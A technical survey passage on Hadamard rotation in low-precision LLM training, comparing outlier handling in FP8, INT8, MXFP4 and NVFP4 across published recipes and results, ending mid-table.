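The effect of random signs seems to depend on model size. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from NVIDIA, compares three options in a 12-billion-parameter model: a new sign pattern for every transform, one fixed pattern for the whole run, and no sign flips. The model did worse without flips, but a fixed pattern worked as well as changing it for every transform. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the three options were indistinguishable. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*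 (2026) reports stable training with a plain Hadamard matrix and no random signs. A single fixed pattern is therefore an easy precaution, and the main route in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses one with 16 entries, built into the code.

### The fast transform

Rotating a vector of 4,096 entries by ordinary matrix multiplication takes 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million multiply-adds. The recursive structure of the matrix allows a much cheaper method, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which works through the vector in pairs. For (6, 2, −2, 2) it goes as follows:

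1. Replace each pair of neighbours by its sum and difference: (6 + 2, 6 − 2, −2 + 2, −2 − 2) = (8, 4, 0, −4).
2. Do the same for entries two places apart: (8 + 0, 4 − 4, 8 − 0, 4 + 4) = (8, 0, 8, 8).
3. Divide by √4 = 2, which gives (4, 0, 4, 4).

A vector of 4,096 entries needs 12 such rounds, or about 49,000 additions and subtractions.

The saving matters because the rotation runs in 16-bit arithmetic. In *HadaCore*, Agarwal, Astra and colleagues (2024) estimate that if an INT8 version of Llama 2 7B did its rotations by ordinary matrix multiplication, its linear layers would need about 110% of the compute of the 16-bit original. Their own code combines the two methods by treating 16 entries at a time as a small dense multiplication. This takes twice as many operations but runs on the Tensor Cores, where arithmetic is about eight times as fast. The code typically ran 1.1 to 1.4 times as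 fast as the best existing library on NVIDIA's A100, and 1.0 to 1.3 times as fast on the H100.

### Why small blocks

Most training recipes rotate blocks of 16 or 32 values instead of whole rows. The rotation matrix then has copies of a smaller H along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the algebra above still holds.

Tseng and colleagues give two reasons against a full-length rotation. In the weight-gradient product, the shared dimension is the tokens, which large runs distribute over many GPUs, so a full-length rotation would require sending activations between them. The rotation also has to take less time than the 4-bit multiplication it protects, or a developer would be better off using FP8.

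For the weight gradient of the w₃ layer in Llama 2 7B, rotating both operands in blocks of 16 takes about 0.5% as many multiply-adds as the product itself. Rotating all 4,096 tokens of a sequence together by the same dense method would take 137% as many. Blackwell chips multiply four to six times as fast in 4-bit as in BF16, so a BF16 rotation in blocks of 16 takes nearer 2–3% as long as the 4-bit product. Tseng and colleagues calculate that below a block size of about 256, the chip spends more time reading the data than rotating it.

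Measured overhead is higher than that arithmetic suggests. On AMD's MI350X chips, Llama 3.1 8B trained at 17,640 tokens per second in MXFP4, a 4-bit format with one scaling factor for every 32 values. Adding a rotation along the shared dimension lowered this by 7.6%, to 16,305.

Smaller blocks spread an outlier less. NVIDIA's engineers tested the effect of block size by training their 12-billion-parameter model with blocks of 16 for 3.4 trillion tokens, then switching to other sizes. Blocks of 4 raised the loss, and blocks of 128 lowered it only slightly. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, every size from 2 to 128 gave virtually the same result. The engineers chose 16, which matches NVFP4's scaling blocks. The native MXFP4 recipe also uses 16 rather than 32, because 16 ran 8% faster in its code.

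### Outliers in rows and in columns

A rotation mixes values along only one dimension of a matrix, so its effect depends on how the outliers are arranged. In the activation matrix X, where each row is a token, outliers tend to stay in the same few channels and so form columns. For example, four tokens might each have the activations (30, 1, 1, 1).

Rotating across channels turns every row into (16.5, 14.5, 14.5, 14.5). The largest value in each row was 30 times the others before the rotation and is only 14% larger than them afterward.

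Rotating across tokens instead mixes the four 30s with each other. The first column becomes (60, 0, 0, 0) and the others become (2, 0, 0, 0), so the outlier has doubled and is still 30 times as large as its neighbours. Flipping the sign of one token before rotating prevents the doubling, but the first column's entries keep their magnitude of 30 and the ratio stays the same.

Rotation along the shared dimension mixes different things in each of a linear layer's three products:

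| Product | Shared dimension | Outliers that rotation can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, XWᵀ | input channels | activation outliers in particular channels |
| Input gradient, G_Y W | output channels | gradient outliers in particular channels |
| Weight gradient, (G_Y)ᵀX | tokens | outliers at particular tokens |

*HALO* (Ashkboos, Nikdan et al., 2025), which presents a method for fine-tuning in low precision, reports that gradient outliers run along rows, where each row is a token. In the 15th layer of Llama 3 8B, a few tokens had large gradients in nearly every channel. A rotation would help with such outliers in the product that computes the weight gradient, but not in the one that computes the input gradient.

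### How often the pairing is right

Kim, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHOP*, classified the tensors of three models after 30 training steps. For each matrix, they measured how unequal the variances of the rows were, did the same for the columns, and corrected both measures for the matrix's shape. They called the pattern row-wise if the row measure was more than twice the column measure, and column-wise if the column measure was more than twice the row measure. They classified all other matrices as having no pattern.

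Weight outliers never showed a pattern, and activation outliers were either column-wise or had no pattern. Gradient outlier patterns varied. Outliers occurred at particular tokens, the pattern usually described, in only 8 of 112 layers in Llama 3.2 1B, 46 of 252 in Instella-3B and 38 of 224 in Llama 3.1 8B. Outliers in particular output channels were far more common, occurring in 84, 144 and 119 layers respectively. Outliers at particular tokens appeared mainly in the attention layers of early blocks and in the key projections of the last ones, where many tokens attend to the same few. HALO's observation may differ because it comes from fine-tuning a trained model.

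Kim and colleagues then looked at which operands are multiplied together in each product. The table gives the number of linear layers where they judged that rotating along the shared dimension was enough.

| Product | Llama 3.2 1B | Instella-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 112 of 112 | 252 of 252 | 224 of 224 |
| Input gradient | 104 of 112 | 206 of 252 | 186 of 224 |
| Weight gradient | 0 of 112 | 3 of 252 | 5 of 224 |

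The counts include pairs in which neither operand had a pattern, where rotation has little to spread. The weight-gradient product comes out badly because it sums over tokens, while most outliers in both of its operands belong to particular channels:

| Gradient outliers | Activation outliers | Llama 3.2 1B | Instella-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output channels | Input channels | 69 | 111 | 92 |
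| None | Input channels | 20 | 60 | 63 |
| Output channels | None | 15 | 33 | 27 |
| Tokens | Input channels | 8 | 45 | 37 |
| Other pairs | | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In tests on artificial matrices and on tensors from Llama 3.2 3B, the effect of rotation on the error of single matrix products depended on where the outliers lay in the two operands. Rotation helped most when the outliers of both operands lay along the shared dimension, a case that never occurred in the three models. It helped somewhat when only the first operand's outliers lay along that dimension. In the other cases it had little effect or increased the error.

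### How far to trust the patterns

Two training studies found the opposite. In NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-parameter model, rotating the inputs of the weight-gradient product lowered the loss, while rotating those of the forward or input-gradient product raised it. *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that rotation was harmful in the forward pass, though it helped in both backward products. Kim and colleagues' patterns suggest that the forward product should have been the safest place to rotate and the weight-gradient product the worst.

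Block scaling may be part of the explanation. The blocks run along the shared dimension, so in the weight-gradient product each channel has its own scaling factors, and a column of equally large values does no harm. Kim and colleagues make the same point, and observe that real outlier columns mix a few very large values with many ordinary ones, and that the ordinary ones lose accuracy. But a rotation across tokens can even out such columns. The pattern of a whole matrix therefore predicts the error within a block less well than the classification suggests. The error of a single product is also an imperfect predictor of training loss, because errors in the forward pass affect everything computed after them.

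Kim and colleagues classify each tensor once, at the start, arguing that patterns stay the same. Their evidence covers only 300 steps of Llama 3.2 3B, or about 157 million tokens, whereas SwiGLU channels in Llama 2 7B became strongly aligned only after 125 billion tokens. Activation patterns probably last, since Chen, Liu and their co-workers found outliers in the same channels at checkpoints throughout the training of a 370-million-parameter model. Whether gradient patterns also last is an open question.

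### Taking the outliers out

Where rotation doesn't suit the operands, AdaHOP removes the worst rows or columns first. If B has outlier columns, the software splits it into B_res, with those columns set to zero, and B_out, which contains only them:

AB = A·B_res + A·B_out

It rotates the operands of the first part, multiplies them in MXFP4, and computes the second part in BF16. To find the outliers quickly, it computes the variance of the first 64 entries in each row or column and removes the 64 rows or columns with the highest variance. In most weight-gradient products, these are activation channels. Removing 64 of 4,096 channels leaves more than 98% of the computation in 4 bits.

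Kim and colleagues chose to remove 64 columns after measuring error and speed for different numbers of columns. This cut the error by 88% on artificial matrices, but by only 26% on real tensors from Llama 3.1 8B. On the real tensors, the multiplication took 47% longer (0.113 milliseconds instead of 0.077), an increase they call marginal. Over a whole training step the slowdown is smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B runs at 15,804 tokens per second, about 3% slower than with rotation alone. For the rare pairs with outliers at particular tokens and in particular input channels, a second version of the method uses BF16 throughout.

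### Rotating from the left

HALO keeps every large multiplication in low precision and adds rotations in the other direction. A rotation along an outer dimension doesn't cancel inside the product, so the software has to undo it on the result. With Q for conversion to low precision, the forward product is

Y = Q(XH) Q(WH)ᵀ

The backward pass reuses the same rounded matrices:

G_W = [Q(G_Y)ᵀ Q(XH)] Hᵀ

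G_X = [Q(G_Y) Q(WH)] Hᵀ

The software has thus already spread the channel outliers in the activations that enter the weight-gradient product, which the rotation across tokens could not do. Reuse also saves memory and gives the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights. NVIDIA's engineers also wanted that consistency, so they left the weights unrotated and applied rotation only to the weight-gradient product, which doesn't use the weights.

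For outliers at particular tokens, HALO's second level rotates the gradient from the left, so that tokens mix with each other:

G_X = H [Q(HᵀG_Y) Q(WH)] Hᵀ

Each of the three products can have any combination of rotations on the left, on the right and along the shared dimension, which gives 8³ = 512 possible schemes. To choose among them, Ashkboos, Nikdan and colleagues compared the weight gradients of a partly converted Llama 3 8B with those of the BF16 model in one fine-tuning step. The cosine similarity was 0.909 when they converted only the backward products and 0.323 when they converted only the forward product. Rotating the forward product's operands raised it to 0.883, so the forward rotation mattered most. They used the left rotation in the input-gradient product, whose errors pass on to earlier layers, but not in the weight-gradient product, where it would need two extra transpositions.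 They use the left rotation for INT8 and no rotation for FP8.

In theory, rotating the outer dimensions is the right choice when both operands have outliers in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues derive a bound in which it reduces the error by a factor of √(mn) for an m × n product, which would be thousands in a typical layer. The bound assumes full-length rotations and perfectly regular outliers. Rotating the outer dimensions also moves more data. In their speed test, HALO's scheme trained Llama 3.1 8B at 14,251 tokens per second, 13% slower than rotation along the shared dimension alone.

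### Folding the rotation into the weights

A model that has finished training can avoid most of this extra computation. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024), a method for running models in 4 bits, rotates the whole residual stream by one randomised Hadamard matrix R. It multiplies every weight matrix that writes to the stream by R, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. The rotation is then part of the stored weights and takes no time when the model runs.

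The normalisation between the two matrices could get in the way, but rotation doesn't change the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by:

RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x) R

The learned gains would break this rule because they multiply each channel separately, so QuaRot first merges them into the next weight matrix. SwiGLU also breaks the rule, because it multiplies two projections channel by channel. The input to w₃ therefore still needs a rotation while the model runs, though the inverse rotation can be merged into the w₃ weights. Queries and keys also need a rotation while the model runs, after the step that adds position information.

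In the HALO paper, Ashkboos and colleagues argue that training can't use the same trick. The derivative of the normalisation at a vector x, leaving out a constant, is

J(x) = (1/‖x‖)(I − xᵀx/‖x‖²)

A rotation R folded into the weights survives the backward pass through RMSNorm exactly. RMSNorm satisfies RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R. Its Jacobian J does not have this simple property, but it doesn't follow that the rotation is lost. Rotating x gives J(xR) = RᵀJ(x)R, so a rotated gradient gR becomes gR · RᵀJ(x)R = gJ(x)R, which is the original result, also rotated.

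Their other reason is stronger. Weight matrices act on channels, so they can't absorb a left rotation, which mixes tokens.

Folding also stops working during training because the weights keep changing. He and colleagues' comparison of AdamW with SOAP suggests that AdamW can build new outliers in single channels of the rotated stream. For a model trained from scratch, folding would achieve nothing even at the start, because rotating a matrix of independent, normally distributed weights gives another random matrix of the same kind. Folding works again once training has ended and the weights are fixed, and HALO's finished models use it to run with only two rotations in each block.

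## Does Hadamard rotation help at FP8?

Hadamard rotation usually does not help at FP8. FP8 already represents small values accurately alongside large ones, so rotation has little to improve and can reduce accuracy. It helps most in formats with evenly spaced values, such as INT8, or with very few bits. At FP8 it should help only when an outlier is so large that ordinary values fall below the format's range, and there seems to be no published pretraining experiment that tests this case in the linear layers.

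### The same vector in FP8 and INT8

E4M3 stores the vector (104, 1, 1, 1) exactly. Multiplying it by H₄ gives (53.5, 51.5, 51.5, 51.5). E4M3 values between 32 and 64 are 4 apart, so all four entries round to 52. Rotating back gives (104, 0, 0, 0), so the three 1s are lost.

This calculation leaves out the scaling factor. A power-of-two factor, as in MXFP8, gives the same result because it only shifts the exponents. A factor that maps the largest value exactly to the format's maximum changes the numbers but not the conclusion for E4M3, whereas the conclusion for INT8 is the opposite.

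| Conversion of (104, 1, 1, 1) | Without rotation | With rotation, after rotating back |
|---|---|---|
| E4M3, power-of-two factor | 104, 1, 1, 1 | 104, 0, 0, 0 |
| E4M3, exact factor | 104, 1.04, 1.04, 1.04 | 101.3, 1.91, 1.91, 1.91 |
| INT8, exact factor | 104, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 103.8, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 |

Rotation cuts INT8's error on the small values from 18% to 5%, but with the same kind of factor, it raises E4M3's error from about 4% to 91%.

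The error in a layer's output depends on the weights. Suppose they are (0.01, 1, 1, 1), so the outlier is multiplied by the smallest weight and the exact output is 4.04. Without rotation, E4M3 rounds 0.01 to 0.0098 and the output is 4.02. With rotation, the weights become (1.505, −0.495, −0.495, −0.495) and round to (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The four rotated activations all round to 52, so the output is 0.

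### Why the two formats respond differently

On a uniform grid, rotation reduces every rounding error because it shrinks the largest value, which sets the spacing. According to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), rotating blocks of b values in INT8 can reduce the expected squared error of a layer's output by at most a factor of b.

In floating point, the error is roughly proportional to each value, so the largest value hardly matters as long as the others stay in range. Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto (2026), in *KBBQ*, derive the expected squared error of a dot product in such a format:

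error² ≈ (σ_w² + σ_x²) · Σₖ (wₖxₖ)²

Here σ² is the mean squared relative rounding error of the weights or activations. For E4M3 it is about 0.0007, a typical error of 2.7% per value. Rotation leaves the dot product unchanged but changes the sum of squares on the right. In the example with the tiny weight, that sum rises from about 4 to about 8,400, so the typical error grows from 0.08 to 3.4, nearly as large as the output. If the weights were (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) instead, the largest weight would multiply the outlier, and rotation would cut the sum to a quarter.

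Rotation therefore helps FP8 when large activations are multiplied by large weights, and hurts when they are multiplied by small ones. Whalen and colleagues tested the formula on six model families of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using E4M3 with one scaling factor per tensor. Excluding a term that depends on the data, it predicts a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5 decibels, and the measured median was 28.4.

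They then compared that data-dependent term in four trained models with the value a random rotation would produce. In the median matrix product, rotation would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.1 to 0.7 decibels, depending on the model. Individual products differed from the formula by about 1 decibel, so the expected harm is small by comparison. The formula ignores underflow and clipping, and the measurements cover only forward products in finished models, not gradients.

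*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of rotations and related methods, reports a sharper contrast between INT8 and FP8 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. The same random Hadamard rotation lowered the INT8 error by about 1.6 effective bits and raised the FP8 error by about 0.2. If one bit means halving the error, the rotation cut the INT8 error to about a third and raised the FP8 error by about 15%.

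Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (2026) that large activations in this layer tended to fall on channels with small weights. Rotation mixes the channels and removes that favourable arrangement. They showed this effect on specific matrices, so the size of the FP8 penalty may differ for others.

### HALO's fine-tuning runs

HALO, the fine-tuning method with rotations on both sides of a product, has the most complete training results across formats. Ashkboos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for one epoch on each of three datasets: GSM8K (math word problems), ViGGO (text about video games) and a set of SQL queries. They used E4M3 for FP8 and E3M2 for FP6, with one scaling factor per tensor throughout, and kept the embeddings and output head in BF16. Each score is an average over five seeds.

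| Format | Rotation | GSM8K | ViGGO | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | none | 69.3 | 94.0 | 79.9 |
| FP8 | none | 69.2 | 93.2 | 80.3 |
| FP6 | none | 62.3 | 92.9 | 79.2 |
| FP6 | channels | 66.5 | 93.6 | 80.2 |
| FP6 | channels and tokens | 67.4 | 93.6 | 80.0 |
| INT8 | none | 4.5 | 56.0 | 74.7 |
| INT8 | channels | 62.3 | 93.2 | 79.4 |
| INT8 | channels and tokens | 68.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 |

FP8 without rotation matched BF16 on GSM8K and SQL. On ViGGO it scored 0.8 points lower than BF16, slightly more than twice the combined standard error. Two earlier methods with finer scaling factors, SwitchBack and Jetfire, scored almost the same on ViGGO in FP8 (93.2 and 93.1), so the gap is unlikely to come from outliers sharing a scale with other values.

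Rotation helps most in INT8. Without it, the model solved almost no GSM8K problems, and full rotation brought it to within a point of BF16. The effect in FP6 is between those in INT8 and FP8. In the standard version of E3M2, an FP6 format, the largest value is 448 times the smallest positive value, compared with 127 times in INT8 and 229,376 times in E4M3, so an outlier pushes far more values to zero in FP6 than in FP8. SwitchBack and Jetfire, neither of which rotates, scored 62.7 and 62.8 on GSM8K in FP6, barely above plain per-tensor FP6.

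Small scaling blocks can provide much of the same benefit as rotation. In MXFP6, which has one scale factor for every 32 values, the model scored 67.8 on GSM8K without rotation, higher than in per-tensor FP6 with channel rotation. Rotating channels in MXFP6 raised the score only to 68.0, and rotating both channels and tokens raised it only to 68.9. At 4 bits, *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) likewise reports a small gain from rotation in MXFP4 and a slight loss in the more finely scaled NVFP4.

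The table has no rotated FP8 row because Ashkboos and colleagues left FP8 out of their comparison of rotation levels, since FP8 already recovered the BF16 accuracy. They did use rotation with FP8 in LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The FP8 scores were 69.4, 94.2 and 80.0, against 69.4, 94.1 and 80.0 in BF16. Rotation does no visible harm at FP8, but without an unrotated FP8 run, we can't tell whether it helped.

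One HALO result on gradient similarity should not be counted as a gain for FP8. Rotating the forward product's operands raised the similarity of the weight gradients to those of BF16 from 0.323 to 0.883, but the paper doesn't name the format. It was probably INT8, which the paper used to compare rotation placements on the same model and dataset. A similarity of 0.323 means that the gradients were about 71 degrees apart, which would fit the collapse of unrotated INT8 on GSM8K but not FP8's score of 69.2.

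### The cost in speed

Rotation also takes time. Ashkboos and colleagues timed three consecutive Llama 3 8B blocks on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with 512-token sequences. The table gives the speed relative to BF16 with and without channel rotation.

| Sequences per batch | FP8, no rotation | FP8, rotated | INT8, no rotation | INT8, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27× | 1.07× | 1.52× | 1.26× |
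| 8 | 1.32× | 1.19× | 1.63× | 1.43× |
| 16 | 1.32× | 1.22× | 1.67× | 1.51× |
| 32 | 1.24× | 1.16× | 1.63× | 1.50× |

Rotation removed about a third of FP8's speed gain at the two larger batch sizes and three quarters of it at the smallest. Without rotation, INT8 is faster than FP8 on this card, but it needs rotation of tokens as well to match BF16's accuracy, which reduces its speed-up to between 1.15 and 1.38.

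In complete fine-tuning runs on four cards, unrotated FP8 ran 1.36 times as fast as BF16, and fully rotated INT8 ran 1.35 times as fast. On eight cards, both ran about 1.4 times as fast. FP8 therefore gives about the same speed without the extra transforms, so INT8 with rotation makes most sense on hardware that lacks FP8.

Code that combines rotation with the conversion to FP8 can reduce the slowdown because it reads each tensor only once. The slowdown on the RTX 4090 therefore need not be the same on every chip.

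### Outliers too large to spread

Wehrstedt warns that rotation in FP8 training may add so much numerical error that its net effect is negative, and that a single extreme outlier may leave a distribution with two peaks.

Rotating in BF16 can introduce rounding error before any conversion to FP8. For example, rotating (3000, 1, 1, 1) gives (1501.5, 1499.5, 1499.5, 1499.5). BF16 values in this range are 8 apart, so these round to (1504, 1496, 1496, 1496). Rotating back gives (2996, 4, 4, 4), so each 1 has become a 4.

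The two peaks appear because the entries of a Hadamard matrix differ only in sign. For (1, 104, 1, 1), the rotated values are 53.5, −51.5, 51.5 and −51.5, which cluster around +52 and −52. In a scaled E4M3 tensor, both clusters may land near the ends of the range, where neighbouring values are furthest apart, leaving the dense values near zero unused. Random sign flips don't help, since they only change which entries are positive.

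Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *LightRot*, a method for running models in 4 bits. Rotation dispersed outliers up to about 100 times the size of ordinary values, but outliers thousands of times the size of ordinary values left two peaks. Their fix lines up the outlier with the row of the Hadamard matrix that contains only 1s. All the rotated values then sit around a single peak away from zero, and the software subtracts an offset before conversion. In the 5% of groups with the worst outliers in LLaMA 2 7B, this cut the range by a factor of 3.87 on average. FP8 training can't use this fix directly because it normally applies a scaling factor with no offset.

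Rotation can also fail when several outliers in one vector add up. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) describes two feed-forward output layers with huge activations where conversion was less accurate after rotation than with no transform. In some rotated positions, all the outliers had the same sign, so their contributions accumulated and the largest value did not fall far enough. This explanation concerns the step size of a uniform grid, so rotation can fail on extreme outliers even in the kind of format that suits it best.

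### The nearest pretraining evidence

No published work appears to compare FP8 pretraining with and without rotation in the linear layers, under either per-tensor or block scaling. The nearest test is in attention. In *FLAMIA*, Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) developed fast attention code for Blackwell chips and tried rotating the queries and keys across the channels of each head.

Their MXFP8 version effectively shares one scaling factor across 32 tokens and all the channels of a head, or 4,096 values when a head has 128 channels. On keys with outlier channels, rotation raised the cosine similarity between the attention output and a high-precision reference from 0.749 to 0.816. In the 4-bit version, which has one factor for every 16 values, rotation lowered the similarity from 0.937 to 0.857. The researchers explain that blocks of 16 values already isolate the outlier, and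 rotation spreads it across all the blocks.

In this test, rotation made the MXFP8 calculation, which uses a coarse shared scale, more accurate. In training, its effect was within run-to-run variation in both formats. Velikonivtsev and colleagues left it on for heads with 128 channels because one default was simpler than a separate setting for each format. They don't give the size of the training runs they compared, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

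Ashkboos and colleagues pretrained TinyLlama-1.1B on 22 billion tokens with several combinations of number format and rotation, but they reported no separate loss for FP8 with rotation. FP8 without rotation matched BF16, and both reached a loss of 2.55. FP6 converged only when both channels and tokens were rotated, and its loss was 2.70. INT8 diverged at every level of rotation, although full rotation had worked in INT8 fine-tuning.

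HALO's fine-tuning does test per-tensor FP8 on a model that already has outliers. Llama 3 8B developed them during pretraining, and per-tensor FP8 handled them well enough for a short run. But the SQL dataset, the largest of the three, contains at most about 15 million tokens at 512 per example, while the Llama 2 7B run of Fishman and colleagues diverged after more than 200 billion. Apertus, which switched to per-tensor FP8 after a long BF16 run, looked stable for another 300 billion tokens before its loss rose sharply. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning give the weights almost no time to align or grow, so we can't tell from it whether rotation would prevent either failure.

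Arithmetic suggests that whether rotation helps depends on the scaling method. With dynamic per-tensor scaling, rotating blocks of 16 can reduce a lone outlier of 30,000 to 7,500. Values in other tokens would then round to zero below about 0.016 instead of 0.065. This would help tokens without outliers, but the outlier's neighbours in its own block would still lose accuracy. Block scaling also protects the other tokens, and it does so without mixing the outlier into its neighbours.

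With delayed scaling, rotation could make clipping worse. Suppose the past maximum came from a lone value of 50, which a rotation of four entries reduces to 25. The clipping limit is then 50 without rotation and 25 with it. If the next vector is (880, 1, 1, 1), all four rotated entries are near 440, so the conversion clips each one to 25, and rotating back gives (50, 0, 0, 0). Without rotation, the conversion would also clip the outlier to 50 but would keep the three 1s.

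Researchers whose FP8 runs collapsed have used remedies other than rotation. Fishman and colleagues rescaled the SwiGLU channels, and Liang and colleagues added a penalty on large activations. Both methods kept the models close to BF16, which may be why nobody has yet tested rotation in a 200-billion-token run.

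## What has rotation achieved in 4-bit training?

Rotation has helped several groups train 4-bit models whose final loss is within about 1–2% of a BF16 or FP8 run's. Most recipes combine it with stochastic rounding of gradients, and NVIDIA's recipes also keep some layers in BF16.

### Why 4 bits need more help than 8

A 4-bit number has only 16 codes. In E2M1, the format that MXFP4 and NVFP4 share, they represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The largest value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, so if the largest magnitude in a scaling block is M, E2M1 rounds everything below M/24 in magnitude to zero. An outlier more than 24 times the size of the other values in its block therefore rounds them all to zero. In E4M3, it would have to be about 459,000 times their size.

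Suppose a block holds one 30 and fifteen 1s. Scaling the block so that 30 becomes 6 turns each 1 into 0.2, which rounds to zero. Rotating the block with H₁₆ first gives one value of 11.25 and fifteen of 7.25. After scaling, these become 6 and 3.87, which round to 6 and 4. Rotating back gives 30.9 for the outlier and 0.94 for each of the others. The result is this accurate because 3.87 happens to lie close to a representable value. E4M3 would have preserved the 1s without rotation.

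The scaling factor also affects how much rotation helps. MXFP4's factors are powers of two, so the largest value in a block often lands well below 6, the top level. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a block whose maximum is just over 3. The factor rounds up, the maximum rounds to 3, and the levels 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4's factors have fractional bits and mostly avoid this. Jokar argues that a coarse scaling factor makes rotation more useful, while an uneven grid makes it less useful. Accordingly, when finished models run in 4 bits, rotation still helps MXFP4 and is close to neutral for NVFP4.

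### NVIDIA's recipe

The longest 4-bit run with rotation is NVIDIA's, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model has a few attention blocks and many Mamba-2 blocks, which carry information between tokens through a running state. The recipe has four parts:

- It rotates both inputs of the weight-gradient product in blocks of 16.
- It rounds gradients stochastically.
- It gives each 16 × 16 block of weights one scaling factor, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
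- It keeps the linear layers of the first two and last eight of the 62 blocks in BF16, 16% of the total.

The reference run used FP8, so the results do not show how NVFP4 compares with BF16 at this training length. The NVFP4 loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 loss for the first 80% of training, and the gap then widened to slightly more than 1.5% by the end as the learning rate fell. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were 62.58 in NVFP4 and 62.62 in FP8. NVFP4 averaged about three points lower on two coding tests, a difference NVIDIA's engineers suspect is noise.

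To measure each part's contribution, the engineers took the model at 3.43 trillion tokens, removed one part at a time and continued training. The loss got worse without rotation, without stochastic rounding and without the square weight blocks. Rotation was therefore still useful late in a long run, but this experiment doesn't show whether a model could have trained without it from the start.

According to the paper's main text, rotating the other two products brought no measurable benefit at smaller scales. This understates the result in the appendix, where loss rose for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The engineers suspect that rotation adds rounding error that outweighs the benefit of removing outliers. They think one reason the size of the rotation mattered only in the 12-billion-parameter model is that larger models have more outliers.

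Better rotation would probably not close much of the remaining gap, because the recipe's rotation acts in the backward pass, and returning only that pass to BF16 recovered nothing. Returning only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

### Rotating both backward products

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) extended the recipe into Mosaic NVFP4 and tested it against BF16 over 1 trillion tokens. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. Mosaic NVFP4 rotates the inputs of both backward products in blocks of 128 and draws new random signs during training. It also replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which combines a random rotation with a correction factor for each block so that rounded gradients are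 correct on average and less noisy.

The dense model's final loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss, and the mixture-of-experts model's was less than 0.81% above it. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than those of NVIDIA's 2025 recipe on the same models.

Agrusa and colleagues added the changes in steps, using 400-billion-token runs. The step that widened the rotation lowered the loss, but it changed the products, the block size and the signs together. The largest gain came from a later step, which introduced both MS-EDEN and a method that tries two scaling factors for each block. Since MS-EDEN needs random rotations, rotation helps here partly by correcting gradient bias, as well as by spreading outliers.

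Even this recipe diverged in the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens when every layer ran in NVFP4. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented the divergence. The researchers also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. Many other studies of rotation in 4-bit training stop at about 150 billion tokens or sooner.

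### MXFP4 runs of up to 160 billion tokens

Kim and colleagues tested AdaHOP on five models trained from scratch in MXFP4 on C4. AdaHOP chooses between rotation and outlier extraction based on where the outliers lie. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens | BF16 | No rotation | Plain rotation | HALO | AdaHOP, level 1 | AdaHOP, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
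| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 billion | 52.76 | 37.96 | 51.70 | 52.43 | 52.60 | 52.73 |
| Instella-3B | 40 billion | 55.75 | 44.72 | 54.56 | 54.86 | 55.25 | 56.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 billion | 56.88 | 29.38 | – | 56.68 | 56.68 | 56.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 billion | 61.19 | – | – | 60.23 | 60.95 | 60.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 160 billion | 61.68 | – | – | 60.37 | 61.63 | 61.43 |

Plain rotation along the shared dimension recovered about 90% of what MXFP4 had lost in the two models where Kim and colleagues tried it. AdaHOP added roughly another point. AdaHOP's level 1 stayed within 0.5 points of BF16 in all five models, and its training loss stayed within 0.01 of BF16's in the two models trained on 40 billion tokens. Level 2, which computes a few sensitive products entirely in BF16, wasn't consistently better.

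The unrotated models lost 11 to 27 points, which is strong evidence that MXFP4 needs rotation or something like it. The evidence for one rotation scheme over another is weaker, because many of the differences between schemes are about as large as the uncertainty in a single benchmark. AdaHOP does train faster than HALO.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* covers Llama-style 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 160 billion tokens. An MXFP4 run that combined stochastic rounding with a fixed-sign rotation of the weight-gradient inputs finished with a loss 2.11% higher than BF16 and trained about twice as fast. A run that used NVIDIA's library and kept the last four blocks in BF16 finished with a loss 0.87% higher than BF16, but was slower than the MXFP4 run. The two recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much rotation contributed.

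### AMD's conflicting results

*Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, a study by AMD and Pennsylvania State University, switched the three products of each linear layer from FP8 to MXFP4 one after another. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on C4 and counted the tokens it needed to reach a set validation score. The baseline was FP8. (The study calls the target a perplexity of 3.3, but this is almost certainly the loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 27.)

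| Products in MXFP4 | No fix | Stochastic rounding | Rotation with random signs | Rotation without random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
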